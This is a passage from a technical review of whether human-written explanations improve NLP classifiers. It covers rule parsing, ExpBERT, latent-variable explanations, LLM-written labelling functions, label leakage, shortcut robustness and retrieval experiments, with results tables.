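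Hancock and colleagues also used the parsed explanations as extra input features for a classifier, without unlabelled text, to separate the value of the explanations from that of the unlabelled text. Average F1 was 28.9 with 30 plain labels, 37.1 with the features and 46.6 with the full method, so slightly more than half of the gain came from applying the explanations to unlabelled text. With perfect translations, the features alone reached 42.3, and the unlabelled text accounted for only a quarter of the gain.

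### Loosening the rules

Rules parsed from explanations are usually right when they apply, but they cover few examples. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, collected 170 explanations for TACRED, a dataset of relations between people, organisations and other entities. The resulting rules had a precision of 83% and a recall of 14%. On restaurant reviews, recall was 4%. Annotators tend to write narrow conditions to make sure the explanation fits the example. If an annotator says that a review is positive because "fair" comes directly before "price", the rule misses both "reasonable price" and "a fair enough price".

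Their method, NExT, replaces most yes-or-no checks with scores between 0 and 1. A small network compares the keyword with each word and short phrase in the sentence, so "reasonable" might score 0.8 as a match for "fair". A distance condition scores 1 if it holds and a fixed lower value, say 0.5, if the sentence narrowly misses it. Multiplying the word and position scores gives "a fair enough price" a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0. If an explanation has several clauses, NExT combines their scores p and q as follows:

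p AND q = max(p + q − 1, 0), p OR q = min(p + q, 1), NOT p = 1 − p

Each unlabelled sentence gets the label of its best-matching rule, and better matches count for more in the classifier's loss.

Wang and colleagues compared NExT with training on the labels that annotators could produce in the same time. They also trained on those labels with Mean Teacher, which uses unlabelled text but no explanations. The table gives F1 scores. SemEval is another relation dataset, and the last two columns cover review sentiment.

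| Training | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurants | Laptops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from the same time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Same labels, plus unlabelled text | 25.9 | 52.2 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| Only sentences that match a rule exactly | 41.4 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| Strict rules with combined votes, as in BabbleLabble | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| NExT | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

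For relation extraction, NExT's gain came from the explanations, because Mean Teacher gained nothing from the unlabelled text. For reviews, Mean Teacher achieved most of NExT's gain without explanations, with 2.7 of 4.4 points on restaurants and 9.7 of 10.8 points on laptops. The remaining difference on laptops is smaller than the variation between runs.

Nearly all the benefit of loosening the rules came from matching similar words. Requiring exact words lowered F1 by 3.8 to 8.9 points, while requiring exact distances lowered it by at most 1 point. On TACRED, the 170 explanations worked as well as about 2,500 labels. An explained example took about twice as long to annotate as a labelled one, so the explanations took roughly one-seventh of the time.

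### Using a pretrained model instead of a parser

NExT still needs a parser, and its annotators worked from a list of conditions the parser supports. *ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) removed this restriction. Its explanations can be statements like "two people went on a honeymoon", which no rule about word positions captures.

They start with a copy of BERT trained on natural language inference. For each input x and explanation eᵢ, it takes x as the premise and eᵢ, with the two names filled in, as the hypothesis. Its output is a vector I(x, eᵢ) of 768 numbers that represents how the two relate. The vectors for all n explanations form one long list of features:

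v(x) = [I(x, e₁), I(x, e₂), ..., I(x, eₙ)]

A small classifier then learns from labelled examples to use v(x) and similar vectors for a short description of each relation, while BERT's weights stay fixed. The explanations apply to the whole dataset, so the researchers wrote only 40 for the marriage task, 28 for the disease task and 128 for TACRED. The table shows F1 scores with the full labelled training sets.

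| Features | Marriage | Disease | TACRED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 52.9 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Same explanations, through BabbleLabble's parser | 53.6 | 49.1 | – |
| BabbleLabble's explanations, through its parser | 58.3 | 49.7 | – |
| Explanations made of random words, through BERT | 56.4 | 49.6 | – |
| ExpBERT | 63.5 | 52.4 | 67.9 |

The parser was almost useless on explanations that people hadn't written for it. The random words are a useful control, like the random highlights in studies of images. On the marriage task, they account for 3.5 of the 10.6 points gained, so about a third of the improvement came from having more features and the rest from the content of the explanations.

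ExpBERT doesn't use unlabelled text, but it does depend on what BERT learned from other data, including many labelled inference pairs. With 40 explanations and about 2,000 labelled examples, it matched the marriage classifier trained on 22,000 labels without explanations. Murty and colleagues call this a 20-fold reduction in labels, although these figures give about 11-fold. On TACRED the reduction was threefold, from 68,000 labels to 23,000. Each explanation took about a minute or less to write, so writing them took little time compared with labelling thousands of examples.

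Other sources of knowledge can help more than explanations. On the disease task, explanations added 2.7 points, and features from a database of known links between chemicals and diseases added another 6.7.

### Explanations as latent variables

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, consider the case where many examples have labels but only a few have explanations. They treat each missing explanation e as a latent variable, something that the model assumes exists but that the data don't show. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct label:

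log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | e, x) + log p(e | x) − log q(e | x, y)]

Here q is a language model that generates an explanation from the input and its label, and E is the average over the explanations it could generate. The classifier is p(y | e, x), and p(e | x) measures how well the explanation suits the input when the label is unknown.

Training alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the explanation generator learns to reproduce the human explanations where they exist. For other examples, it learns to favour explanations that suit the input and lead the classifier to the right label. In the M-step, the generator stays fixed and the classifier learns from its explanations.

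The model that writes explanations needs the label as input, so it can't help classify a new sentence. Zhou and colleagues instead retrieve ten explanations from similar sentences. BERT processes the new sentence with each explanation, and the classifier uses the average of the resulting vectors. Retrieving explanations didn't reliably help in Hase and Bansal's later experiments.

This method improved F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points over BERT on four datasets, using all their labels and 70 to 203 explanations. When the researchers replaced 80% of the words in the explanations with random ones, the two review classifiers did worse than BERT without explanations. A second version uses fewer labels and adds self-training, in which the model labels sentences and generates explanations for them.

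| Training | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurants | Laptops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, few labels | 25.1 | 49.3 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-training, no explanations | 36.9 | 59.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 |
| Self-training with explanations | 42.5 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 63.6 |

On the two relation datasets, self-training without explanations supplied 60–68% of the total gain, and the explanations added 5.6 and 6.9 points. The larger gains on reviews are harder to interpret because self-training started from a poor model. Scores on reviews are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive, negative and neutral classes. A model that gives every review the same label can score up to 33.3, so BERT had learned almost nothing from its 107 and 135 labelled reviews.

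### Language models as rule writers and annotators

Language models can now replace the parser by writing the labelling functions as code, often without an explanation from a person. *EvoPool* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write Python functions over 12 rounds. Up to 500 labelled examples show which classes the current functions handle badly, and a filter removes imprecise or redundant functions. A small classifier, trained on the same labelled examples, then combines the functions' votes with a vector representing the text.

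The table shows the macro-F1 of each method's labels for chemical-protein relations and types of legal clause. All the model-written functions come from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

| Source of the labels | Chemicals and proteins | Legal clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions written in one go (better of two methods) | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o mini labels each example | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Functions written by people | 47.3 | 55.6 |
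| EvoPool | 58.3 | 36.5 |

Much of EvoPool's lead over human-written functions on the first task may come from how it combines votes. With a simple majority vote, its functions scored 47.9, about the same as the human-written ones, and a classifier trained on the text vectors alone scored 46.4. On legal clauses, some classes had too few labelled examples to train the combining step, so Xu and colleagues used a majority vote, and the human-written functions scored much higher.

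Model-written rules share some of the weaknesses of parsed ones. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes the words and phrases that simple rules rely on as "strong but narrow signals". Rules fail when the label depends on how two texts relate. In an early trial on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, EvoPool's functions labelled every claim as lacking enough information. Xu and colleagues had to supply ready-made comparisons between claim and evidence, including the output of a natural language inference model. The pair about the blond child poses the same problem, because no list of word patterns covers every way two sentences can conflict.

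People can still help write the rules. In *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person and a language model fill in a structured form with the labels, the words that indicate them and how to combine the matches. Li and colleagues report that users reached similar or higher accuracy in much less time than with manual labelling, with Snorkel (a standard tool for labelling functions) or with labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. These comparisons test whether making rules easier to write helps, but not whether asking annotators to explain individual labels does.

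Alternatively, the written reasons can be given directly to a language model that labels each example itself, without converting them to rules. The prompts in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) list criteria for each label, followed by the tweets to classify. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) uses a frontier model to evaluate each candidate in context, where earlier systems would have combined the votes of many functions.

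Whether a language model works better by labelling examples directly or by writing labelling functions depends on the task. When Xu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label FEVER claims directly, it scored 87.1, compared with 84.1 for a classifier trained on labels from functions that the same model wrote. On chemicals and proteins, direct labelling scored 43.0 and the functions 60.2. This second task has ten specialised categories, and the 500 labelled examples probably convey distinctions that Gemini could not infer from the text. For 100,000 examples, the functions were also between 4,500 and 31,000 times faster than calling a language model for each one.

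OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes models trained to label content according to a written policy. In a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied several policies correctly at once, the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that reasons from the policy. Such reasoning is also too slow and expensive to apply to everything on a platform, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal version should check.

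## Does training a model to write explanations improve its answers?

Training can teach a model to write explanations itself, instead of turning a person's explanations into rules or features. Learning to explain why a blond child can't have brown hair might also make the model better at choosing the label "contradiction". Whether this can work depends partly on where the explanation goes in the output.

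### Three set-ups

Let x be the input, y the correct label and e the human explanation. If the model answers first and then explains, the loss for one example is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y)

The model gives its answer before it writes the explanation, so the explanation can't change that answer. Training on explanations can help only indirectly, by improving weights that the model also uses to choose the answer.

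If the model explains first and then answers, the loss is

L = −log p(e | x) − log p(y | x, e)

At test time there is no human explanation, so the model writes its own, ê, and chooses the label using p(y | x, ê). This can help with hard questions when the explanation is good, but a bad one can lead to a wrong answer. Training doesn't prepare the model for mistakes in its own explanations, because the label always follows a human explanation during training.

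Explanation can also be a separate auxiliary task, with the loss

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log p(e | x)

Here one model has two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the second. At test time people ask only for the label, so the explanation again affects the answer only through the shared weights. (The same kind of loss can train a language model to predict written criticism of its outputs.)

In each case the explanation is much longer than the label and can dominate the loss. The network that Camburu and colleagues trained on e-SNLI was about as uncertain of each next word in the explanation as if it were choosing among 10.6 equally likely words. At that level of uncertainty, a ten-word explanation adds about 24 to the loss, while a label that the network gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. They multiplied the label term by 0.6 and the explanation term by 0.4, which gave the best accuracy on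 held-out data.

### Early results

Even with this weighting, the explanations didn't improve the answers. Over five runs, average accuracy was 84.01% with labels alone and 83.96% when the network answered and then explained.

Camburu and colleagues also tried explaining first, with one network writing an explanation and another predicting the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71%. The second network was almost 97% accurate when given human explanations, so the weak point was the network that wrote the explanations. In a hand-checked sample, about 64% of its explanations were correct. When a model predicted the label first, only 35% of the explanations that followed a correct label were correct, though the researchers had chosen that model's settings for label accuracy, not explanation quality.

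Training on explanations also had small benefits on other tasks. The researchers reused the network's sentence vectors in ten other language tasks. On four, these vectors did significantly better than vectors from label-only training, and on one they did worse. As a control, the researchers trained a network to reproduce the two input sentences instead of an explanation. Its vectors were worse on six tasks and better on two, so the benefit depended on what the network learned to write. On inference pairs from two other datasets, explanations raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

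Rajani and colleagues reported a much larger gain. They trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write CoS-E explanations from the question and answer options. BERT then chose an answer using the question and GPT's explanation. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6% on the three-option questions, but fell from 56.7% to 55.7% on the harder version with five options. Giving BERT the human explanations only during training raised accuracy to 65.5% with three options and 58.2% with five.

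The gain of almost nine points is hard to attribute to the human explanations, because GPT also added knowledge that BERT lacked. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the two-stage design and did not reproduce the gain. With GPT-2 writing the explanations and BERT answering, accuracy on the three-option questions was 63.2%, compared with 67.9% for BERT alone.

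Rajani and colleagues also showed that a bad explanation can sharply lower accuracy when it comes before the answer. When they replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, compared with 50% without any explanations.

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a pretrained model that reads and writes text, to give an answer and then explain it. The model learned to write something like "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" when the word "explain" came before a film review. Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, beat the previous best scores on e-SNLI (92.3% against 91.6%) and film reviews (99.0% against 92.2%). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanations, because the earlier results came from different models, and the one for film reviews dated from 2008. On MultiRC, the previous best came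 from a T5 model of the same size trained without explanations. Its F1 score was 87.6, one point higher than that of the model that explained its answers.

Narang and colleagues then removed most of the explanations from the training data but kept all the labels. Accuracy on e-SNLI was roughly the same with 100 explanations as with one for each of the about 549,000 pairs. If the explanations had been improving the answers, removing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy.

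CoS-E is a poor test of what good explanations can do. In a sample of 100, raters judged that only 16% of its human explanations supported the answer, compared with 78% for e-SNLI. For example, one annotator's entire explanation for a question about what you fill with ink to print was "health complications".

### Label leakage

Label leakage is a particular problem in explain-then-answer training, because the model can make the answer loss, −log p(y | x, e), very small by copying the answer from the explanation e. At test time the model writes the explanation itself, so it effectively predicts the label while writing, and copying that prediction into the answer doesn't make it more accurate.

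An experiment in *LIREx* (2020) shows this dependence. The researchers trained a classifier on SNLI pairs, each with the best explanation from NILE, an earlier system that used the label when generating explanations. The classifier's test accuracy was 91.5% with the best explanations and 85.6% with randomly selected ones, so it had learned to rely on clues to the label. When the explanations were generated without the label, switching from the best to random ones lowered accuracy only from 91.8% to 91.6%. These explanations may all have been relevant, or the classifier may have mostly ignored them.

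Hase and colleagues measured leakage by training a T5 model, called a simulator, to predict the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

They don't consider every leaking explanation bad, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. Their question is whether it also helps the simulator understand the answer in context. An explanation scores +1 if adding it to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They average these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then take the mean of the two averages:

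LAS = ½ (LAS_leaking + LAS_non-leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 reduce it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 17 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is a gain of only 5.

Human explanations scored 14.7 on CoS-E and 4.3 on e-SNLI. Explanations from a model that learned to write them as an auxiliary task scored −7.1 and −15.8, mainly because the non-leaking ones misled the simulator. The best system wrote a separate explanation for each option before choosing an answer, and scored 10.3 and 6.7.

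However, better explanations didn't make the answers more accurate. The table shows accuracy for T5 models with 220 million parameters, trained on a tenth of the e-SNLI data or all of CoS-E.

| Training | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Answer, then explain | 88.0% | 69.0% |
| Explanation as an auxiliary task | 88.4% | 69.3% |
| Explain, then answer | 87.7% | 66.7% |
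| Explain each option, then answer | 87.7% | 68.8% |

None of the differences from label-only training is statistically significant. The margin of error is about 0.6 points on e-SNLI, which makes a large benefit there unlikely. On CoS-E it is about 3 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. With all the e-SNLI training data, the label-only model reached 91.0%, the auxiliary-task model 91.1%, and the answer-then-explain model 91.2%.

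### Agents that learn to predict explanations

The clearest gains come from a very different kind of task. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated rooms. Each room had four objects, and the agent was rewarded for picking the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the rest purple, while each shape, texture and size was shared by two objects. The agent has to compare all four, because the wrong object could look unique if it compared only three.

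During training, the agents predicted short explanations as an auxiliary task. Some explanations described the object in front of the agent, and others gave the features that made its choice right or wrong. The agents had no prior knowledge of language and received no explanations at test time.

Agents solved the task more than 90% of the time with explanations. Without explanations, they did little better than chance in three-dimensional rooms. In simpler two-dimensional rooms, agents without explanations learned to pick the right object when it stood out by colour or position, but generally not when it stood out by shape or texture.

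Another experiment tested whether explanations can determine which of several equally good rules an agent learns. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so choosing by any of the three earned the same reward. This is the same problem as with beaks and branches in photographs of birds. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents whose explanations mentioned only one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

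In the hardest experiment, agents had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward throughout each four-trial episode. In the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand to change one feature of an object, then pick an object and see whether it got a reward. In the last trial, the wand no longer worked, and a correct choice earned ten times as much. Agents trained on rewards alone never learned to experiment with the wand, but agents that also predicted explanations did.

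Explanations unrelated to the room gave no benefit, and those that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done helped much less than the full ones. Training the agent to reconstruct what it saw didn't give the same benefit, even though it provides far more information. Giving the agent the explanations as inputs didn't help, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a target.

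These controls are strong, but each condition had only two to five runs, and the explanations came from a program that was always right and responded to each action. People annotating an agent's behaviour would be slower and less consistent. In the wand experiment, the explanations also named the feature that mattered, which the agent would otherwise have had to work out from occasional rewards. There was much less room for explanations to help the text classifiers above, since they could already learn their tasks fairly well from labels.

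### Small models trained on a large model's reasons

Explanations written by a larger model have also improved text models. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, about ten worked examples per task and had it write reasons for the training examples. They then trained much smaller T5 models to predict the label or write the reason, depending on a tag at the start of the input.

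The table gives accuracy for T5 models with 220 million parameters. ANLI contains deliberately difficult inference pairs, CommonsenseQA is the source of the CoS-E questions, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| PaLM's reason, then the answer | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
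| PaLM's reason as an auxiliary task | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Reason from a 20-billion-parameter model as an auxiliary task | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |

Writing explanations as an auxiliary task improved accuracy on all four datasets, but writing the explanation before the answer lowered accuracy slightly on two of them. A small model often can't reproduce PaLM's reasoning well, and with the auxiliary task it doesn't have to at test time.

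Hsieh and colleagues also report that training with reasons requires fewer labelled examples. A model trained with reasons on 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples did better than one trained with labels alone on all of them. Beating label-only training on the full dataset took 25% of the examples for ANLI, 75% for CommonsenseQA and 80% for SVAMP.

The e-SNLI figure depends on a weak baseline. Hase and colleagues' label-only T5, also with 220 million parameters, reached 88.1% with a tenth of the same training data, about what Hsieh and colleagues' label-only model reached with all of it. With all the data, Hase and colleagues' model reached 91.0% without explanations, higher than the 89.5% Hsieh and colleagues' model reached with PaLM's reasons. The two teams may have used different versions of T5 or different settings, but a better-trained label-only model would have left less room for the reasons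 to help. The six-point gain on ANLI is more convincing evidence, because models of this size still make many errors on that task.

These results also don't show that explanations written by people would have the same effect. PaLM's explanations give the small model some of PaLM's knowledge as well as the reason for each label. They are also cheap to produce, so they can be worthwhile even if they only slightly reduce the number of human labels needed.

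### Protection against shortcuts

Most of these studies measured accuracy on data similar to the training data, where a shortcut can be as useful as a good reason. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, added shortcuts to the training data. For example, in one version of a dataset of social media posts, every offensive post mentioned a username and no harmless post did. In the main experiments, the shortcuts were the length of the text, the tense of its first verb, whether its first noun was plural, and which of two automatically formed groups of similar texts it belonged to.

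The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 1,000 examples per dataset, either with labels alone or with a human explanation before each label. The 500 test examples didn't contain the shortcut. In CREAK, the model judges whether a claim is true, in ComVE which of two sentences makes more sense, and in SBIC whether a post is offensive. The last two columns show averages over the four shortcuts.

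| Dataset | No shortcut, labels only | No shortcut, explain first | Shortcut, labels only | Shortcut, explain first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

When the training data had a shortcut, having the model explain before answering raised accuracy by 13 points on e-SNLI and 10 on CREAK. Without a shortcut, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4 points on three of the four datasets. An experiment that used only training data without a shortcut would therefore have made the explanations look slightly harmful.

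The method doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is. An annotator explaining why a post is offensive has no reason to mention its length or its first noun, so a model that learns to write such explanations gets practice using other features. On e-SNLI, the correlation between the model's answers and the shortcut fell from 0.49 to 0.18. But the protection was far from complete. When length was the shortcut on SBIC, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the model scored 50.4% with labels alone and 53.4% with explanations.

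Ross, Peters and Marasović got more mixed results in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022). They trained models with 140 to 774 million parameters on natural language inference and commonsense questions, and tested them on examples where known shortcuts fail. With little training data, writing explanations made some models more robust on some tasks. With more data, it tended to make models rely more on shortcuts. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

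The two studies are compatible. Ludan and colleagues used a very large model and only 1,000 examples, the conditions under which Ross, Peters and Marasović would expect explanations to help most. The shortcuts in Ludan and colleagues' study also predicted the training labels perfectly, whereas a natural shortcut such as "nobody" in SNLI fails on some training examples, so training on labels alone somewhat discourages the model from relying on it.

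### How much depends on the reasons themselves?

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) includes the control that most of this work lacks. The study fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to rate how natural, complete and on-topic conversations were. Three other language models supplied the ratings and explanations for six collections of conversations. Training on ratings and explanations together gave better predictions than training on ratings alone for all three qualities in all six collections.

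The benefit mostly carried over to unfamiliar data. Models trained with explanations had lower error on naturalness in 27 of the 30 cases where the training and test conversations came from different collections. When models were trained on a mixture of all six collections, explanations cut the squared error by a third on 500 conversations rated by experts.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from an ordinary dictionary gave little or no benefit. Words drawn at random from the other explanations worked better than ratings alone, even though they formed no sentences and contained no reason for the particular rating. Real explanations worked best. So part of the gain came from practice with the vocabulary people use to discuss conversations, and part from the explanations' content.

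The researchers describe the first part as regularisation, similar to adding noise to images. That doesn't fully explain why dictionary words, which are even noisier, didn't help. The first 25 to 50 words of an explanation gave most of the benefit, and explanations usually began with an overall verdict, so the model may have learned partly from a second version of the label, expressed in words. Since language models supplied the training ratings, most of the tests measure how well Mistral imitates them.

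### Reasoning without human reasons

Language models can now learn to reason in writing without human explanations to copy. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, described in *Nature* in 2025. An early version, R1-Zero, learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers.

This is explain-then-answer, but with a different objective. The probability that the model gives the right answer is a sum over every explanation it might write:

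p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Training on a human explanation makes that one explanation more likely, whether or not it helps the model, whereas rewarding correct answers makes any explanation that leads to the right answer more likely. The people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E already knew the label and had to justify it in a sentence. Narang and colleagues' model produced the explanation "Books are often found in backpacks", which is a fair justification for choosing a backpack but doesn't help much in ruling out a suitcase. Learning to write such sentences is different from learning to work out an answer, which may be why training on explanations improved answers so little.

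Human-written explanations can still help when the model almost never finds the answer itself. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each question during training, which reinforces those with above-average rewards. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of the eight succeeds 83% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, at least one succeeds less than 1% of the time. For nearly every question, all eight rewards are then zero and the model learns nothing, whereas it could learn from a written solution immediately.

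Rewarding correct answers also requires a person or program that can tell which answers are correct. This is easy in arithmetic but much harder when judging the quality of a conversation or an ethical decision, which is one reason to include the reasoning in the responses a model trains on.

Rewarding a model for the right label does not remove a shortcut either. In Ludan and colleagues' altered data, a model could get the full reward on every training example by calling every post with a username offensive, whatever reasoning it wrote first. Training on the human explanations encouraged the model to use the rest of the post.

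## When can a model make use of an explanation at all?

Explanations helped in some of the studies above but made no difference in others, and the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Hase and Bansal therefore designed an artificial task that let them control what each explanation contained and which examples it applied to. They then tried the same method on three real datasets.

### What index 962 stands for

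Each input in the task is a sequence of 20 integers. For example, one sequence begins with 962 and 1, and its other 18 integers are seven 17s, two 80s, two 27s and one each of 34, 40, 50, 53, 54, 67 and 99. The 962 is an index that stands for a hidden list of four integers: 80, 40, 17 and 27. The 1 is an indicator that the pair 80 and 40 determines the label, whereas a 2 would indicate 17 and 27. The label is 1 if the first integer of the pair occurs more often in the sequence than the second, and 0 if not. Here 80 occurs twice and 40 once, so the label is 1. The explanation is the index followed by its list, (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

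Hase and Bansal compare the index to the topic of a question, the indicator to what the question asks about that topic, and the explanation to facts that a model may lack. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on 5,000 sequences with 500 indexes, so ten sequences shared each explanation. The 50,000 test sequences were new but used the same indexes. A network could therefore do well without explanations by learning each index's list from the labels.

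Nobody writes explanations for the test sequences. Instead, a retriever searches the training explanations for ones that suit the new input. It turns the input x and each explanation e into vectors, f(x) and f(e), and a classifier predicts the label y from the input together with what the retriever finds:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) · p(e | x), with p(e | x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x))

The sum runs over the k explanations with the highest p(e | x). Suppose the retriever gives a probability of 0.9 to the explanation for index 962 and 0.1 to an irrelevant one. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 with the relevant explanation and 0.5 with the other, the total is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.93. Giving more weight to the relevant explanation would raise the total, so the ordinary loss on the labels also trains the retriever, and nobody has to mark which explanations are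 relevant. In the main experiment, the model used 36 explanations at a time, in six groups of six. When training on an example, it never received that example's own explanation, which could leak the label and would not be available at test time.

Without explanations, RoBERTa was about 62% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With retrieved explanations, it was above 98% accurate. Training on 50,000 sequences without explanations gave 87%, so 500 distinct explanations improved accuracy more than 45,000 extra labels did.

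### Six conditions

By varying the task, Hase and Bansal arrived at six conditions for explanations to help.

An explanation helps only if it supplies something the model can't easily work out from the input. When there were only a few indexes, each with hundreds or thousands of training sequences, RoBERTa inferred the rules from the labels and did as well as a model that received the integers directly, so the same explanations would not have helped.

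An easily computed feature must also link explanations to new inputs. Here that feature is the index. Removing it from the sequences lowered accuracy with retrieval from 98.6% to 54.7%, although the explanations were as informative as before.

Explanations written for one example must be relevant to others. To test this, Hase and Bansal gave every training sequence its own index and used new indexes at test time, so no retrieved explanation was exactly right. Retrieval still added 7.6 points when similar indexes had similar integers. But it also added 4.3 points when the researchers paired indexes with integers at random, so an explanation for one index should have been uninformative about another. Relevance therefore seems to account for only about 3 points of the gain.

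The classifier must be able to learn what an explanation means. Hase and Bansal shortened each explanation to the two integers that determine the label, which would make the task easier for a person. Surprisingly, accuracy stayed near 75%, compared with more than 99% when the explanation listed all four integers. A model can reach 75% by answering 1 whenever either pair of integers would give a label of 1. This rule is always right on the half of the test sequences where the two pairs agree, and right half the time on the rest. Hase and Bansal suggest that two integers added to a sequence of integers look like more of the sequence. A network has to learn from examples that they are an instruction to count.

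Even with the full explanations, accuracy stayed near 75% if both pairs always gave the same label in training. In that case, the explanations didn't steer the model away from the shortcut, although this is one of the main things people hope explanations will do. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues' agents did learn to use the feature their explanations named, but they had to predict the explanations instead of receiving them as input.

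The last two conditions are that the classifier must be reasonably good before the retriever starts training, and the retriever must be reasonably good before the classifier starts. This is because the retriever gets its training signal from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier depends on what the retriever finds. Training both from the start failed, but keeping the retriever fixed for the first few passes through the data worked. The retriever also had to start as Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Both conditions come from this way of training, so they don't apply when the model is given the explanation directly.

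Explanations didn't have to be exact or complete. When the researchers shifted each integer at random by up to 2, models with ideal retrieval still reached about 92%, because they could combine several noisy explanations. When each explanation gave only half the list, models with ideal retrieval reached 98%, and those with learned retrieval scored 6 to 8 points lower.

### No measurable gain on real data

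The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on e-SNLI and on two relation datasets, SemEval and TACRED, with and without retrieved explanations. The last column gives the difference in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Training examples | No explanations | Retrieved explanations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.8% | 85.0% | +0.2 ± 1.0 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.5% | 86.0% | +0.5 ± 1.0 |
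| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.9% | 87.6% | −0.4 ± 0.9 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% | +0.4 ± 0.8 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.2% | 75.7% | +0.5 ± 2.3 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 0.0 ± 2.2 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.2% | 84.5% | +0.3 ± 0.8 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.5% | 86.1% | +0.6 ± 0.8 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.3% | 88.6% | +0.3 ± 0.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but seven of the nine are positive, so a small benefit is possible. The intervals make a gain of more than 1.5 points unlikely on e-SNLI and TACRED, but don't rule out a gain of nearly 3 points on SemEval. For comparison, doubling the number of labels on TACRED from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.3 points. The intervals are wider than necessary because they were calculated as if the two models had been evaluated on different test sets.

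Hase and Bansal also tried the retrieval method of Zhou and colleagues, who had reported gains over BERT on both relation datasets. With RoBERTa, the method scored slightly below the model without explanations on both.

They conclude that at least one of the six conditions doesn't hold for these datasets, but this is a conjecture. The experiments with integers show that breaking a condition can make retrieval fail in that task. Nobody has tested which condition fails on e-SNLI or TACRED, or whether meeting all six would be enough on real data.

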